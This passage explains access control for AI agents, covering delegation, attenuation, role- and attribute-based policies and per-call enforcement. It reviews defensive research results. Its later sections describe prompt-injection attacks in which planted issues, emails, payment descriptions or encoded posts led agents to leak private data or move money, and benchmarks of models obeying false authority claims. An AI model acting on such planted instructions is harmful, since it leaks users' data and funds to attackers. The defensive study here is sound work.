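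NIST's own project began in February 2026 with a concept paper by Booth and colleagues, which invited comments on which standards to apply. The candidates included OAuth, OpenID Connect, SPIFFE and MCP. Some of the paper's questions go beyond what those standards cover, including "How might an agent convey the intent of its actions?" and how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict which actions an agent will need. The paper also proposes tracking the provenance of prompts and other inputs so that policy decisions could take it into account. None of the tokens described above contain that information. The initial project covers agents inside an enterprise and excludes external agents from untrusted sources.

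The paper drew more than 600 responses. Ten tenets followed on 27 October 2026 in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the tenets treat each agent as an accountable identity, distinct from the people it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should be involved when the stakes rise. The tenets also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try, and require a record of its actions that it cannot alter.

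NIST's defence against a confused deputy combines delegation, least privilege, a separate policy and deterministic access decisions (the same request under the same rules always gets the same answer), rather than relying on identity alone. NIST concedes that current standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet. NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, offers a summary of the comments and invites feedback on a rolling basis. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the term US federal agencies now use for AI.) A practice guide with working examples is still to come.

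### Chains of agents

So far one agent has done all the work. Suppose it passes part of the job to a second agent, which passes part of that to a third. Write G(0) for the grant Maria gives the first agent, meaning the set of actions it may take for her, and G(i) for the grant held by the agent *i* steps further down. Attenuation is the rule that delegated authority may be narrowed but never widened:

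G(i+1) ⊆ G(i)

An agent that may pay any supplier in the ledger can authorise a sub-agent to pay one of those suppliers, but not an account outside the ledger.

Token Exchange can record a chain of delegation by placing one actor claim inside another. RFC 8693 requires servers to base access decisions on the token's top-level claims and the current actor, and to treat earlier actors as information only. The issuer's rules determine whether the scope shrinks at each exchange.

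Macaroons, a kind of capability token, enforce the narrowing with cryptography. They use HMAC, a function whose output nobody can feasibly compute without the right key:

1. The issuer has a secret key K and computes a first signature, s(0) = HMAC(K, token identifier).
2. Any holder can add a condition c(1), such as "supplier 17 only", by computing s(1) = HMAC(s(0), c(1)).
3. The holder passes on the identifier, the condition and s(1), but keeps s(0).
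4. The next agent can add a condition c(2) in the same way, using s(1) as the key. It can't remove c(1), because that would require s(0).
5. When the token comes back with a request, the issuer starts from K, recomputes the whole series and compares the last signature.

Even when attenuation works perfectly, it limits each agent separately, not what the agents do together. Suppose Maria asks her agent for one office scanner and authorises it to buy one for up to €300. The agent sends two sub-agents to different shops and gives each the same right. Both grants are subsets of the original, so attenuation holds. Each sub-agent then buys a scanner for €250. Neither has exceeded its grant, but Maria now has two scanners and a bill for €500.

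If x(a) and x(b) are the numbers of purchases, attenuation guarantees that x(a) ≤ 1 and x(b) ≤ 1, but not that x(a) + x(b) ≤ 1, as the task requires. The total can exceed 1 even without an attacker. The company's €5,000 limit has a similar gap because it applies to each payment separately, so five payments of €4,800 all pass, for a total of €24,000.

### Shared limits and retries

The first agent could divide the budget in advance, but €150 each would not be enough to buy a scanner, and a single purchase cannot be divided. The sub-agents need to draw on one shared allowance, managed by software outside them.

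A simple counter isn't enough if the software checks it first and updates it afterwards. The request from *a* arrives and finds one purchase left. The request from *b* arrives before the update and also finds one left, so both go ahead. Atomic reservation prevents this by making the check and the update a single step that no other request can interrupt:

1. A sub-agent asks to buy a scanner.
2. If the allowance covers it, the counter sets aside one purchase and the money in a single step, then returns a reservation number. Otherwise it refuses.
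3. The purchasing software places the order only if it has a valid reservation.
4. A successful order makes the reservation permanent. A definite failure returns the purchase and the money to the allowance.

Zhou and Zhang describe Bounded Agents, a research system that tracks a session's history, scope and budget to reject prohibited combinations of actions. Its guarantee about combined actions assumes that the system makes admission decisions one at a time, which the second step provides, and that the restrictions are adequate.

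The word "definite" in the last step is hard to apply in practice. If the shop accepts the order but its reply never arrives, the host can't tell whether the purchase happened. It could buy a second scanner if it releases the reservation and tries again, or leave Maria without one if it gives up. The safe course is to keep the reservation until the shop confirms what happened.

Servers can make retries harmless by recognising a repeated request. In the dashboard example from Biometric Update, the system saves Emily's request but the response times out. If the same authenticated caller retries with an identical request, the system returns the original tracking number and doesn't create a second request. A request for a different dashboard or a higher level of access requires a new confirmation.

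Agents complicate this because their retries may not be identical. Conventional software can resend the same message after a timeout. After an error, a model may rewrite the call with a different payment reference or split the amount in two, and the server could treat these as new payments. For Maria's invoices, ordinary code in the host could label each payment with the supplier and invoice number from the company's records. The server would then refuse a second full payment under the same label, however the model had worded the call.

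### Taking authority back

Suppose Maria cancels the job at 10:05, when three agents already hold tokens that expire at 10:10. A server that checks only the signature and expiry time will accept those tokens for another five minutes. To reject them sooner, it has to check each call with the issuer or receive notice of the cancellation. Frequent checks add delay and make the servers depend on the issuer being available, so short expiry times remain useful as a fallback.

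Cancelling one person's grant shouldn't necessarily disable every agent beneath it. If Maria and a colleague both use the same ledger agent, cancelling her grant should end its work for her without interrupting his. VERA, another system that Zhou and Zhang survey, represents delegation as a graph, with agents as points and grants as links. Revocation removes a link, and a shared agent keeps its access while at least one independent path of authorisation remains valid. Each request must also identify the path it relies on, or the agent might continue Maria's work under her colleague's authority.

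Revoking a token doesn't undo what an agent has already done with it. A sub-agent may have stored a copy of the ledger or queued a payment for midnight. Zhou and Zhang therefore want access control to track delegated agents, derived data and pending operations for as long as the task lasts. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* describes a related problem that incident responders discussed at a NIST workshop with more than 400 participants. When a compromised agent has access to many connected services, isolating one machine may not stop further unauthorised actions. The workshop report lists credential revocation and containment based on an agent's permissions among the areas that need more work.

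### What current frameworks provide

Dantuluri and Sundi examine how much of this protection developers get by default. They assume an attacker completely controls the model's output and ask whether the agent can still exceed the authority delegated to it. They consider four threats: a confused deputy, a stolen token, an agent that gains permissions its task doesn't need, and a compromised sub-agent with excessive access. From these they derive eight requirements, including attenuation, short-lived credentials, revocation and enforcement outside the model.

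The test covered three frameworks for building agents (LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen) and MCP's authorisation rules. By default, the three frameworks met none of the eight requirements. MCP fully met one, short-lived credentials, and met several others in part. The LangGraph result comes from running a scripted agent through the framework's real code, the CrewAI and AutoGen results from inspecting the code that runs tools, and the MCP result from reading the specification. The MCP result is the least settled, because the paper's two tables differ on whether MCP's rules partly cover key rotation, revocation and audit.

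The result for the frameworks is credible, partly because it is unsurprising, since none of them claims to be an authorisation system and developers can add their own checks. Dantuluri and Sundi also cite independent work on a partly overlapping set of frameworks, which found that none of them rechecks a model's calls against the actual argument values by default. If Maria's payment tool were given to a default LangGraph agent, nothing would therefore stop call B unless her company or the payment server added a check.

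They then built a broker of about 160 lines that sits between agents and tools. It issues a narrower token at each handover, ties the token to the receiving agent's workload identity and checks every tool call without consulting the model. It blocked all four threats in their tests and accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens. In 2,000 randomised scenarios with 8,100 possible actions, a compromised sub-agent could reach all 8,100 when agents shared one broad token, but an average of 1.5 with the broker. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds, so the added delay is negligible.

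These results should be read with some caution because both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product in this field, and they have not released the broker's code. They also wrote the insecure system used for comparison, although it models common practice. As they expected, the broker failed one test, in which an attacker who could present the victim's workload identity was able to use a stolen token.

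The claim to block confused deputies holds only when the manipulated call falls outside the grant. Dantuluri and Sundi define the threat as manipulating an agent into using authority it legitimately has, but the broker checks only the token's signature, holder, revocation status and conditions. If Maria's grant covers any supplier in the ledger, call C still gets through. None of the eight requirements caps the combined spending of several sub-agents, so both scanner purchases could also go through.

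## How do roles and attributes become tool permissions?

Before a broker or payment server can enforce a grant, someone at Maria's company has to write down what her agent may do. Administrators usually write such rules using roles, attributes or relationships. To distinguish call A from call B, the rules must cover the bank account inside the call, but many agent systems check only the tool's name.

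### Roles

In *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control*, Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues (2001) define roles with a few sets and relations. (NIST lists a 2012 version as the current standard.) The core model has these parts:

- Users, roles and permissions are three sets. A permission pairs an operation with an object, such as "pay from" with "the company's account".
- User assignment, UA ⊆ Users × Roles, records who holds which role.
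- Permission assignment, PA ⊆ Permissions × Roles, records what each role permits.
- A session *s* belongs to one user and activates some of the roles she holds.

The rights available in a session are the permissions of its active roles:

rights(s) = { p : (p, r) ∈ PA for some role r active in s }

Sessions are useful for agents because they can activate only some of a user's roles. For example, Maria may be both an accounts clerk and a viewer of payroll records, but a session for her invoice agent can activate only the clerk role.

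The model also includes separation of duty, which stops one user from combining conflicting roles. An administrator names a set of roles and a number *n*, and no user may hold *n* or more roles from that set. In Ferraiolo and colleagues' example, one role requests expenditure and another approves it. Maria's company should separate the role that edits suppliers' bank accounts from the role that pays suppliers. If her agent held both, a planted email could make it register the attacker's account and then pay what looked like a genuine supplier.

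A plain role can't distinguish calls A, B and C, because "accounts clerk" includes the right to pay and all three calls are payments. The company could create a narrower role for each supplier and range of amounts, but 60 suppliers and three ranges would require 180 roles for a single job, a problem security engineers call role explosion.

### Attributes and relationships

Attribute-based access control replaces those 180 roles with a rule that looks up facts when a request arrives. Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014) define it in NIST's *Guide to ABAC Definition and Considerations*, and the definition amounts to a function:

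decide(subject, object, operation, environment) → allow or deny

The subject is whoever makes the request, the object is what the request affects, and the environment is the circumstances in which it is made. A role is one attribute of the subject, so role-based control is a special case of this function.

Tool calls don't perfectly fit the NIST guide's definition of attribute-based access control, in which operations come from a fixed set, such as read and write, and have no attributes of their own. A payment has an account and an amount, and both need to be inputs to the access decision. One solution is to treat the proposed payment as the object, with the account and amount as its attributes. But under the guide, an object's creator, an administrator or a scanning tool should assign its attributes, whereas here the model has written them. The policy therefore has to treat them as unverified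 and compare them with values from a source the model can't influence.

Relationship-based access control stores permissions as links between two things, such as "the invoice agent can act on behalf of Maria" or "supplier 17 is an approved payee of the company". The server allows a request if it finds a suitable chain of links. OpenFGA recommends this approach for shared workspaces, where role-based rules would need separate roles for each resource. OpenFGA can also list every document an agent may see, so that a search tool can remove the others before the language model reads the results. However, Surapani and colleagues point out that relationships can't express whether a sequence of steps stays within an approved purpose, and they expect agent systems to combine several access control models.

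### Three limits on one request

The rule for delegated agents intersected Maria's rights with her agent's rights. A safer rule also includes the task:

allowed calls = (calls Maria may make) ∩ (calls the agent may make) ∩ (calls the task needs)

Without the limit on the user, a trainee with no right to pay invoices could have the agent pay them using the agent's own rights. The limit on the task stops an agent that sends mail for Maria on other days from also sending mail while paying invoices.

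The operator's limits and the user's limits must both apply because, as Surapani and colleagues note, a user may ask for something the operator prohibits, and an operator may offer tools that a particular user has no right to use. If an agent has no individual user, only the other two limits apply.

The intersection is only as precise as the sets in it. If the sets contain tool names, the intersection includes "pay an account", which permits paying A, B and C. If they contain complete calls with their arguments, it can permit paying A but not B. The third set is difficult to derive from a sentence like "pay this week's invoices", so we assume for now that someone in the finance department writes it in advance.

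### A policy for Maria's agent

The finance department's policy might look like this:

```
allow a call if
    the user holds the role "accounts clerk"
    and the agent is "invoice agent", acting for that user
    and the task "pay this week's invoices" is open
    and either
        the tool is "read mail" or "look up supplier"
    or
        the tool is "pay an account"
        and the ledger lists the account for a supplier
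        and the amount is a number above 0 and at most 5,000
otherwise deny
```

The table compares this policy with two simpler arrangements. In the first, the company relies on a clerk role that covers all four tools. In the second, it keeps that role but removes the mail-sending tool from the list given to the model.

| Call | Role alone | Role, with mail-sending hidden | Full policy |
|---|---|---|---|
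| A: €1,200 to a listed supplier | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| B: €1,200 to a new account | Allow | Allow | Deny: the ledger doesn't list the account |
| C: €4,800 to a listed supplier | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| D: ledger to an outside address | Allow | Deny: no such tool | Deny: the policy doesn't list the tool |

Hiding the mail-sending tool stops call D because the task doesn't need that tool. Hiding the payment tool isn't an option for stopping B, since the agent needs it for call A. The list of verified accounts stops B because the attacker can change the account in the proposed call but not the one in the ledger.

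Call C still passes unless the policy also requires the amount to match the ledger. That check works only when the company has recorded the amount independently, as it might for an order at an agreed price. For an electricity bill, the invoice may be the only source of the amount.

### Telling the model, or hiding the tool

Developers often write permissions into the model's prompt, for example by telling it to use only the payment tools. In *Prompts Don't Protect*, Uppala (2026) compared this with hiding the forbidden tools. The experiment used 507 tool descriptions modelled on services such as Stripe and GitHub, and 200 hand-written tasks designed to get a model to use a tool outside its agent's area. In one task, a user tells an analytics agent that he is the chief financial officer and orders it to override the access controls and refund $5,000.

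The models saw between 71 and 182 tools per task when nothing was hidden. Uppala measured how often they chose an unauthorised one:

| Model | All tools visible, no guidance | All tools visible, prompt lists the permitted ones | Forbidden tools hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The abstract gives 48 to 68% as the failure rate of models under explicit instructions, but in the results that range applies to models with no guidance. Models given an explicit list of allowed tools and a ban on all others failed in 4 to 37% of cases. The lower range still supports Uppala's main conclusion, because even a 4% failure rate in adversarial cases is too high for an access rule. False claims of authority were especially effective against Claude Haiku 4.5, which chose an unauthorised tool in 96%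 of those tasks without guidance and in 22% with the list.

The zeros follow from the design, since a model can't choose a tool that isn't on its list. A proxy sits between the agent and its tools. Each tool has a tag such as "payments" or "analytics", and each agent presents a signed token containing its role. When the agent asks which tools exist, the proxy returns only those whose tags match the role. It checks the tag again when the agent calls a tool, in case planted text has supplied the name of a hidden one. In a test on one machine, the proxy took a median of about 1.5 milliseconds to process a list of tools.

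The percentages themselves may not apply elsewhere. Uppala worked alone, tried one prompt template, and tested only three models, two of them small models from 2024. In the main experiment, the models also had to call a tool every time. In a second experiment, they could decline, and Uppala gave them 100 requests that no permitted tool could satisfy. With the permitted tools listed in the prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 made no call in 99% of cases, compared with 35% for Qwen and 13% for Llama. But Haiku also completed fewer than 20% of the legitimate requests under every condition.

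Hiding tools also had mixed effects on legitimate work. Llama's success rate rose from 77.9% with the prompt to 82.1% with hidden tools, while Qwen's fell from 60.7% to 48.6%. Uppala cautions against reading these differences as a drawback of the proxy, which denied no authorised call that a model attempted.

The most important limitation for Maria is that the proxy checks a tool's tag but not the call's arguments, so an agent with the payments role could see the payment tool and use it for B.

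### Checking the call and its arguments

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) distinguishes a "capability gate", which determines which tools an agent has, from per-call authorisation, which determines whether a particular call with particular values may proceed. "Capability" here does not refer to an unforgeable token. A schema, which describes a tool's expected inputs, cannot replace per-call authorisation because it can reject a malformed account number but not an attacker's correctly formatted one.

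He read the public source code of three widely used toolkits, at fixed versions, to find out what happens between the model's proposal and the action:

- LangChain and its companion LangGraph find the tool by name, usually validate the shape of the input, and run the tool. Developers can attach callbacks that observe the call, but a callback's return value doesn't block it.
- LlamaIndex checks that a tool of that name exists and passes the model's arguments to it. If no such tool exists, the model gets an error message and the system raises no security alert.
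- Stripe's Agent Toolkit lets developers restrict the available actions and the reach of the access key. Within those limits, it forwards the model's values for amount, customer and other fields.

None of the three had a default check on argument values that blocks a call unless a policy allows it. Mellafe Zuvic doesn't call this a software flaw, and he couldn't inspect what Stripe's remote servers might check. His LangGraph result agrees with Dantuluri and Sundi's test.

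His own control, ScopeGate, sits between the model and the tools and uses no model in its decisions. It processes each call in five stages:

1. Scope: deny the call if the policy doesn't list the tool.
2. Authorisation: deny it if a restricted argument, such as the account, isn't on the approved list.
3. Money: deny it unless the amount is an ordinary finite number between zero and the ceiling.
4. Idempotency: if the policy requires a key that identifies repeated requests, deny the call unless trusted software has supplied one.
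5. Default: allow the call only if it has passed every check, and deny it if any error occurs.

The check in the third stage is easy to get wrong. An early version let through NaN, "not a number", which programs use for undefined results. Any test of whether NaN is greater than a limit comes out false, so a rule that denies amounts above the limit doesn't deny NaN. ScopeGate now requires proof that the amount is in range. Maria's policy does the same by requiring "a number above 0 and at most 5,000".

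In the main demonstration, a fixed model output tried to change a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain's default code made the change in a simulated payment system, and ScopeGate denied the identical call because the account wasn't on the approved list. The other tests gave these results:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 48 prepared attempts to bypass the policy, including altered names and odd number formats | 0 got through |
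| A GLM-5.2 model attacking for 40 rounds, with ScopeGate's reasons for each denial | 0 of 29 unauthorised calls got through |
| Latam-GPT as a payment agent, under attack | Tried the unauthorised payout in 10 of 10 trials; ScopeGate denied all 10 |
| Legitimate calls by two other models | 0 of 10 wrongly denied |

In the 40-round test, nine of the remaining attempts were malformed and two were harmless calls that ScopeGate allowed. Forty rounds gives an attacker few chances. Mellafe Zuvic also wrote the policy, the control and the 48 bypass attempts himself, and all the payments were simulated. The tests are good evidence that the mechanism works as designed, but they can't rule out another error like the NaN one.

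A companion benchmark by Mellafe Zuvic measured how often models propose unauthorised calls. The 12 cheaper models suited to high-volume work averaged 60.3%, and the 15 flagship models averaged 18.9%. He gives no confidence intervals for these averages. Individual models ranged from 0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 100% for GPT-4o mini.

The wording of the attack also mattered. When the planted text presented the harmful action as a step the user's task required, the rate rose from 28.3% to 100% for GLM-4.7, from 2.7% to 45.9% for Mistral Large, and from 0% to 57.1% for Gemma 3 12B. Latam-GPT's rate rose from 32% to 52% in English but fell from 24% to 4% in Spanish, possibly because of how the model was set up. These tests used one author's set of attacks in single-turn scenarios, but they are still a reason not to choose a model by its resistance to crude attacks.

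### Where to put the check

Engineers separate the component that makes an access decision from the component that carries it out. The policy decision point (PDP) evaluates the rules, and the policy enforcement point (PEP) blocks or forwards the request. For call B, they would work like this:

1. The PEP intercepts the proposed payment and sends its details to the PDP.
2. The PDP gets the approved accounts from the ledger. In this architecture, a source of attributes is called a policy information point.
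3. The PDP finds no match and returns "deny".
4. The PEP blocks the payment and reports the denial to the host.

The PEP has to be somewhere every payment passes through. Surapani and colleagues describe six possible places, each with different information about the call:

| Place | What it can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Beside the model | Tool name and arguments | Calls that take another route avoid it |
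| In the agent's host | The task and earlier steps | It depends on one framework |
| Around a single tool | The tool's arguments | It misses the tool's hidden side effects |
| At a gateway or tool server | The token, the operation and the object | It may not know the task or whose text led to the call |
| In an operating-system sandbox | Access to files, networks and programs | It can't judge whether a payment fits the task |
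| At the payment service | The payment and the credential | It often knows only who holds the credential |

Maria's company could check calls both in the host, which has more information about the task, and in the payment server, where the check is harder to bypass. The host could check that the task is open and hide the mail-sending tool, while the payment server compares the account with the ledger. Call B would then fail even if a bug in the host let it skip the first check. ScopeGate can run inside the application, in a separate process on the same machine, or at a central gateway, although Mellafe Zuvic tested it only inside the application.

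AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* argues for fixed controls outside the model's reasoning. AWS has a commercial interest in this advice because it sells a gateway that can inspect individual parameters of a tool call, but the advice matches what Uppala and Mellafe Zuvic found independently.

*AgentGuard* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) runs the component that decides on tool calls and the component that enforces the decisions on different machines. About ten lines of added code connect an agent to a client, which intercepts each call and sends its details to a central server. The server can apply fixed rules, ask a language model, or refer the call to a person, and the client enforces the decision. Rules can refer to the agent's identity, role and trust level, the tool and its arguments, and the session history. An administrator could therefore forbid an agent from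 emailing outside addresses after it has read the ledger, even if each action is acceptable on its own.

Central management helps a company with many agents, because one rule change affects all of them. However, Luo and colleagues report no measurements of how many attacks AgentGuard stops or how much legitimate work it blocks. The agent's side also supplies the agent's identity, role and trust level. Ordinary host code must set those values, because a model that could choose its own trust level could expand its own permissions.

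### Attributes that a model infers

The finance department can keep a list of verified accounts, but no database records whether a payment serves the purpose Maria intended. Some designs ask a language model to judge this. Surapani and colleagues warn that the decision may then rest on attributes "produced by the very model it governs".

Ma, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *MetaPermit*, use a model's judgement but restrict the form it can take. For each proposed call, a model reads the user's request, the tool's description, the arguments and all earlier tool results. It then chooses a value for each of five attributes:

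| Question | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Does the user want an action? | True, false |
| Is the request clear? | Clear, ambiguous, incomprehensible |
| How risky is it? | High, low |
| How does the tool relate to the goal? | Direct, prerequisite, supporting, misaligned |
| Does the request justify the arguments? | Aligned, misaligned |

Fixed rules, applied in order, turn these values into a decision. The first rules deny a call if the user wanted no action, the request is incomprehensible, or the tool or arguments are misaligned. The next two deny a high-risk call if the request is ambiguous or the tool is merely supporting. The system then allows any remaining call that is low-risk or whose tool is needed for a clear request. It denies everything else, including cases where the model's answer is unreadable.

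Ma and colleagues give the example of Alice, who asks her agent to refund Bob $1,500. An attacker, Eve, has planted a note in the transaction history instructing the agent to pay her instead. Both payments use the same tool, but Alice's request justifies only the payment to Bob. MetaPermit therefore denies the payment to Eve and gives the agent the reason, so it can try again with the right recipient.

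Tests of MetaPermit used AgentDojo and AgentDyn, two collections of simulated tasks with planted attacks. With Qwen3-235B, attacks succeeded in 26.5% of cases without a defence and in none of the 7,545 cases with MetaPermit. MetaPermit also reduced task completion under attack from 62.4% to 50.1%. With MiniMax-M2.7, attack success fell from 2.85% to 0.08%, and the six remaining cases were scoring errors. With the much smaller Qwen3-8B, 1.5% of attacks still succeeded.

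Most of the drop in completed tasks came from AgentDyn, whose open-ended tasks sometimes require an agent to follow useful instructions from third parties. Qwen3-235B's completion rate on AgentDyn's GitHub tasks fell from 69.1% to 19.2%. This is worrying for an invoice agent, because an invoice is also a third party's request that the agent may have good reason to follow.

To find out whether the fixed rules helped, Ma and colleagues gave the same model the same information but asked it to permit or deny each call directly. With Qwen3-235B, attacks were rare under both methods, but task completion was 29.3% with MetaPermit and 12.8% with the direct verdict. MetaPermit therefore helped this model mostly by reducing mistaken denials. These figures come from a smaller sample than the main results.

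The fixed rules made decisions more consistent, but more than half of the requests tested still got different decisions when repeated with the same inputs. The researchers ran 50 authorisation requests 20 times each with MiniMax-M2.7. All five attributes stayed the same in every run for only 6% of requests. The final decision stayed the same for 42%, compared with 32% for the direct verdict, which the paper describes as 31% more consistent.

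Another test used 95 malicious calls and planted text that revealed the rules and told the model which values to choose. No call passed, but the text changed the risk attribute from a blocking value to an allowing one in 16.8% of cases. It also changed the attributes for whether the user wanted the action in 2.1% of cases and whether the request was clear in 1.1%. Ma and colleagues describe those last two as immune to retrieved content because they depend only on the user's request. But one model infers all five attributes together, with the retrieved content in its input, so the immunity depends on the model following instructions. Inferring those two in a separate run that receives only the user's words would isolate them from retrieved content.

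The two attributes that compare the call with the request did most of the blocking in this test, and neither changed to an allowing value. They may be less reliable in Maria's case, because she asked only for "this week's invoices", whereas Alice named Bob as the recipient. The accounts in A and B come from tool results, one from the ledger and the other from an email. The model would have to judge which source to trust, and the email's author can try to influence that judgement.

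Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't verify whether an inferred value is correct. NIST's guide suggests handling such values by recording who assigned an attribute and how much confidence it deserves, and letting the policy take this into account. A stricter rule would let an inferred attribute narrow access but never widen it. For Maria, a model's inference that a payment is suspicious could block it even if the ledger permits it, but an inference that a payment is safe couldn't release it to an unlisted account. A mistaken inference would then delay her payment, and the ledger would still protect her against call B.

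### Who maintains the policy

Attributes reduce the number of roles, but someone has to keep the attributes correct. If a genuine supplier changes banks, Maria's policy will block its next payment until a person verifies the new account and updates the ledger. Letting an agent do this from the supplier's email would defeat the policy, because the attacker could then add an account to the approved list by writing to the company.

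Mellafe Zuvic's rule is that no part of a policy may come from a model's output, directly or indirectly, even when someone drafts the policy before the agent runs. AWS, by contrast, lets customers describe a rule in ordinary language, have a model translate it into Cedar, a formal policy language, and review the result. The stricter rule makes sense for lists of payees, where a model would be reading outsiders' text. It seems excessive for an administrator's own sentence about payment limits, provided the drafting model sees no untrusted text. The main danger then is a translation error, which a careful reviewer has a chance of catching.

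The set of tools available to an agent can also change, which Surapani and colleagues call tool-set drift. An agent approved to read a calendar may later gain access to email or payments without any change to its own code. Policies based on tags can make the problem worse. NIST's guide lists as an advantage of attributes that existing rules can cover new users and objects without being rewritten. In Uppala's proxy, this means that a new tool tagged "payments" becomes available to every agent with the payments role. A policy that lists each tool by name, as ScopeGate's does, denies the new tool until someone adds it. Surapani and colleagues also recommend a fresh approval when an existing tool's schema changes, since the tool may then do something different under the same name.

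## Do roles and attributes hold when untrusted text shapes the request?

The finance department's policy doesn't list the mail-sending tool, so it blocks call D, which would email the company ledger to an outside address. This works only while nobody wants the agent to email the ledger. Suppose Maria needs to send the ledger to the company's outside auditor and wants the agent to do it. The company now has to permit an email with the ledger attached, preferably without also permitting call D.

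### Two identical calls

An attribute-based policy is a function of the subject, the object, the operation and the environment. Like any function, it returns the same answer whenever it gets the same inputs. Compare two days on which the agent emails the ledger to the auditor's address:

| | Tuesday | Thursday |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Invoice agent, acting for Maria | Invoice agent, acting for Maria |
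| Operation | Send mail | Send mail |
| Object | The ledger, to the auditor's address | The ledger, to the auditor's address |
| Environment | Office hours, company network | Office hours, company network |
| Who wanted it | Maria | A dishonest employee of the audit firm |

On Tuesday, Maria asked for the email. On Thursday, she asked the agent only to pay invoices, but the employee, who had no right to the latest figures, had planted the instruction to send the email in a message to her. The policy doesn't take who asked for the email as an input, so it must allow both emails or refuse both. The employee gets the ledger if it allows them, and Maria has to send the ledger herself if it doesn't.

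Adding attributes would distinguish some pairs of calls. A list of approved recipients would stop an email to a stranger's address, just as the ledger's list of accounts stops call B. A record of the open task would distinguish Tuesday's call from Thursday's if it stated whether the ledger should be sent. But an attribute helps only with calls that differ in that attribute. The company's electricity bill changes every month, so call C could pay an inflated bill with the same task, account and amount as a genuine bill for €4,800.

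For calls that no attribute separates, the company can only choose the cheaper mistake. Let *q* be the share of such calls that outsiders planted, L the loss from carrying out a planted one, and V the value of carrying out a wanted one. Allowing them all is worthwhile when:

q × L < (1 − q) × V

If a leaked ledger would cost €50,000 and the agent saves Maria €50 of work, the company should allow these emails only if fewer than about one in 1,000 is planted. The company has no good way to estimate this share, *q*, and an attacker can raise it by sending more planted emails.

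### What the limits still guarantee

If every call passes through the policy check, nothing in an email can make a call succeed unless the policy permits it in that session. Call B still fails, and a single payment still can't exceed €5,000. This guarantee doesn't depend on the model's behaviour.

The policy doesn't control which of the calls in P the agent makes. Normally Maria's request determines that, but once planted text has taken over the agent, the attacker chooses, and can do so repeatedly. Surapani and colleagues conclude that the severity of an injection depends on the authority available at the moment of compromise, not on how sophisticated the prompt is. They add that no standard benchmark scores defences this way. Most benchmarks count how often a model follows planted text, so a leaked calendar entry can count as much as an irreversible payment.

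In *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026), the security violation likewise occurs when an unauthorised call reaches the tool that carries it out, not when outside text influences the model. If Maria's agent proposes call B and the host blocks it, no money has moved and no violation has occurred, even though the email misled the model.

### Agents that misused valid access

In published attacks, outsiders have caused harm using only actions the agent was permitted to take. In Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), a developer has one public repository and several private ones on GitHub, and connects an agent to all of them through GitHub's official MCP server. Anyone can post an issue, such as a bug report, in the public repository. The researchers posted an issue containing instructions for the agent, then played the developer and asked the agent to look at the open issues. The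 agent, which ran on Claude 4 Opus, read the private repositories and published details from them in the public one, including the developer's salary.

The owner was entitled to take each of these steps. Invariant Labs therefore found no flaw in the server's code and said GitHub couldn't solve the problem through server-side patches alone. The agent's software asked users to confirm each tool call by default, but many users choose "Always Allow". Invariant Labs proposed limiting agents to one repository per session, enforced by a product it sells. This limit would have stopped the attack, but it would also block any legitimate task that needs two repositories.

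Willison (2025) called the case a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions, and a way to send information out. Maria's agent can read the ledger and opens messages from strangers, so it has all three once it can send mail.

*EchoLeak* (2025) describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work. An outsider's email could make Copilot leak data from the victim's session without the victim clicking anything. The attack got past Microsoft's prompt-injection classifier, and the data left through a Microsoft domain that the product's security policy approved. Researchers at Aim Labs found the flaw and published it after it was fixed. There were no signs that criminals had used it.

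Later demonstrations follow the same pattern. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* reports that Check Point's researchers got ChatGPT to retrieve a victim's email through the victim's connected Gmail account and pass it to an attacker's session. OpenAI has since closed that route. Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe the case closest to Maria's in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*. They sent €0.02 to a customer of the digital bank Bunq, with planted instructions in the payment description. When the customer asked the bank's assistant about recent transactions, it could reply with a convincing phishing message tailored to them. The two work for a security company and were describing their own success, but the route is plausible because anyone who pays a customer can write the payment description.

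In May 2026 an attacker stole about $200,000 in cryptocurrency from a wallet linked to Grok, xAI's chatbot, according to The Insider's Russian-language news report *Хакер похитил $200 тысяч в криптовалюте, спрятав команду для ИИ-бота Grok*. Bankr, an automated payment service, creates a wallet for each account on the social network X that interacts with it, and whoever runs the account controls the wallet. The attacker got Grok to decode a disguised message and post the result, which was a transfer instruction addressed to Bankr's bot. The bot treated the post as an instruction from the wallet's controller and moved the money.

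The bot correctly identified the posting account as Grok's, but the instruction came from the thief. The wallet also held a membership token that widened its transfer rights. The Insider reports that the thief found the token already there, while Attack of the Fanboy's *X user asked Grok to translate a Morse code message* reports that the thief had sent it. An earlier version of Bankr had refused to process Grok's replies because someone else could be behind the instructions in them, but its developers hadn't carried the rule over to the latest version. They restored the ban after the theft, which amounts to refusing both of the two identical emails. One developer said the service had recovered 80% of the money.

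An attacker can sometimes prompt an agent directly, without planting text in something it reads. Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* describes an attack on METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. The attacker found an exposed control page for an agent, prompted the agent to reveal the key it used to pay for model access, and used the key for about three weeks. METR valued the credits at about $600,000.

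Most of the published cases are demonstrations, so they can't show how often such attacks happen. Interest in the attacks seems to be growing. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reported that four research teams had broken AI agents within ten days in July. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported in August that criminals were developing tools for these attacks.

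### Authority and influence

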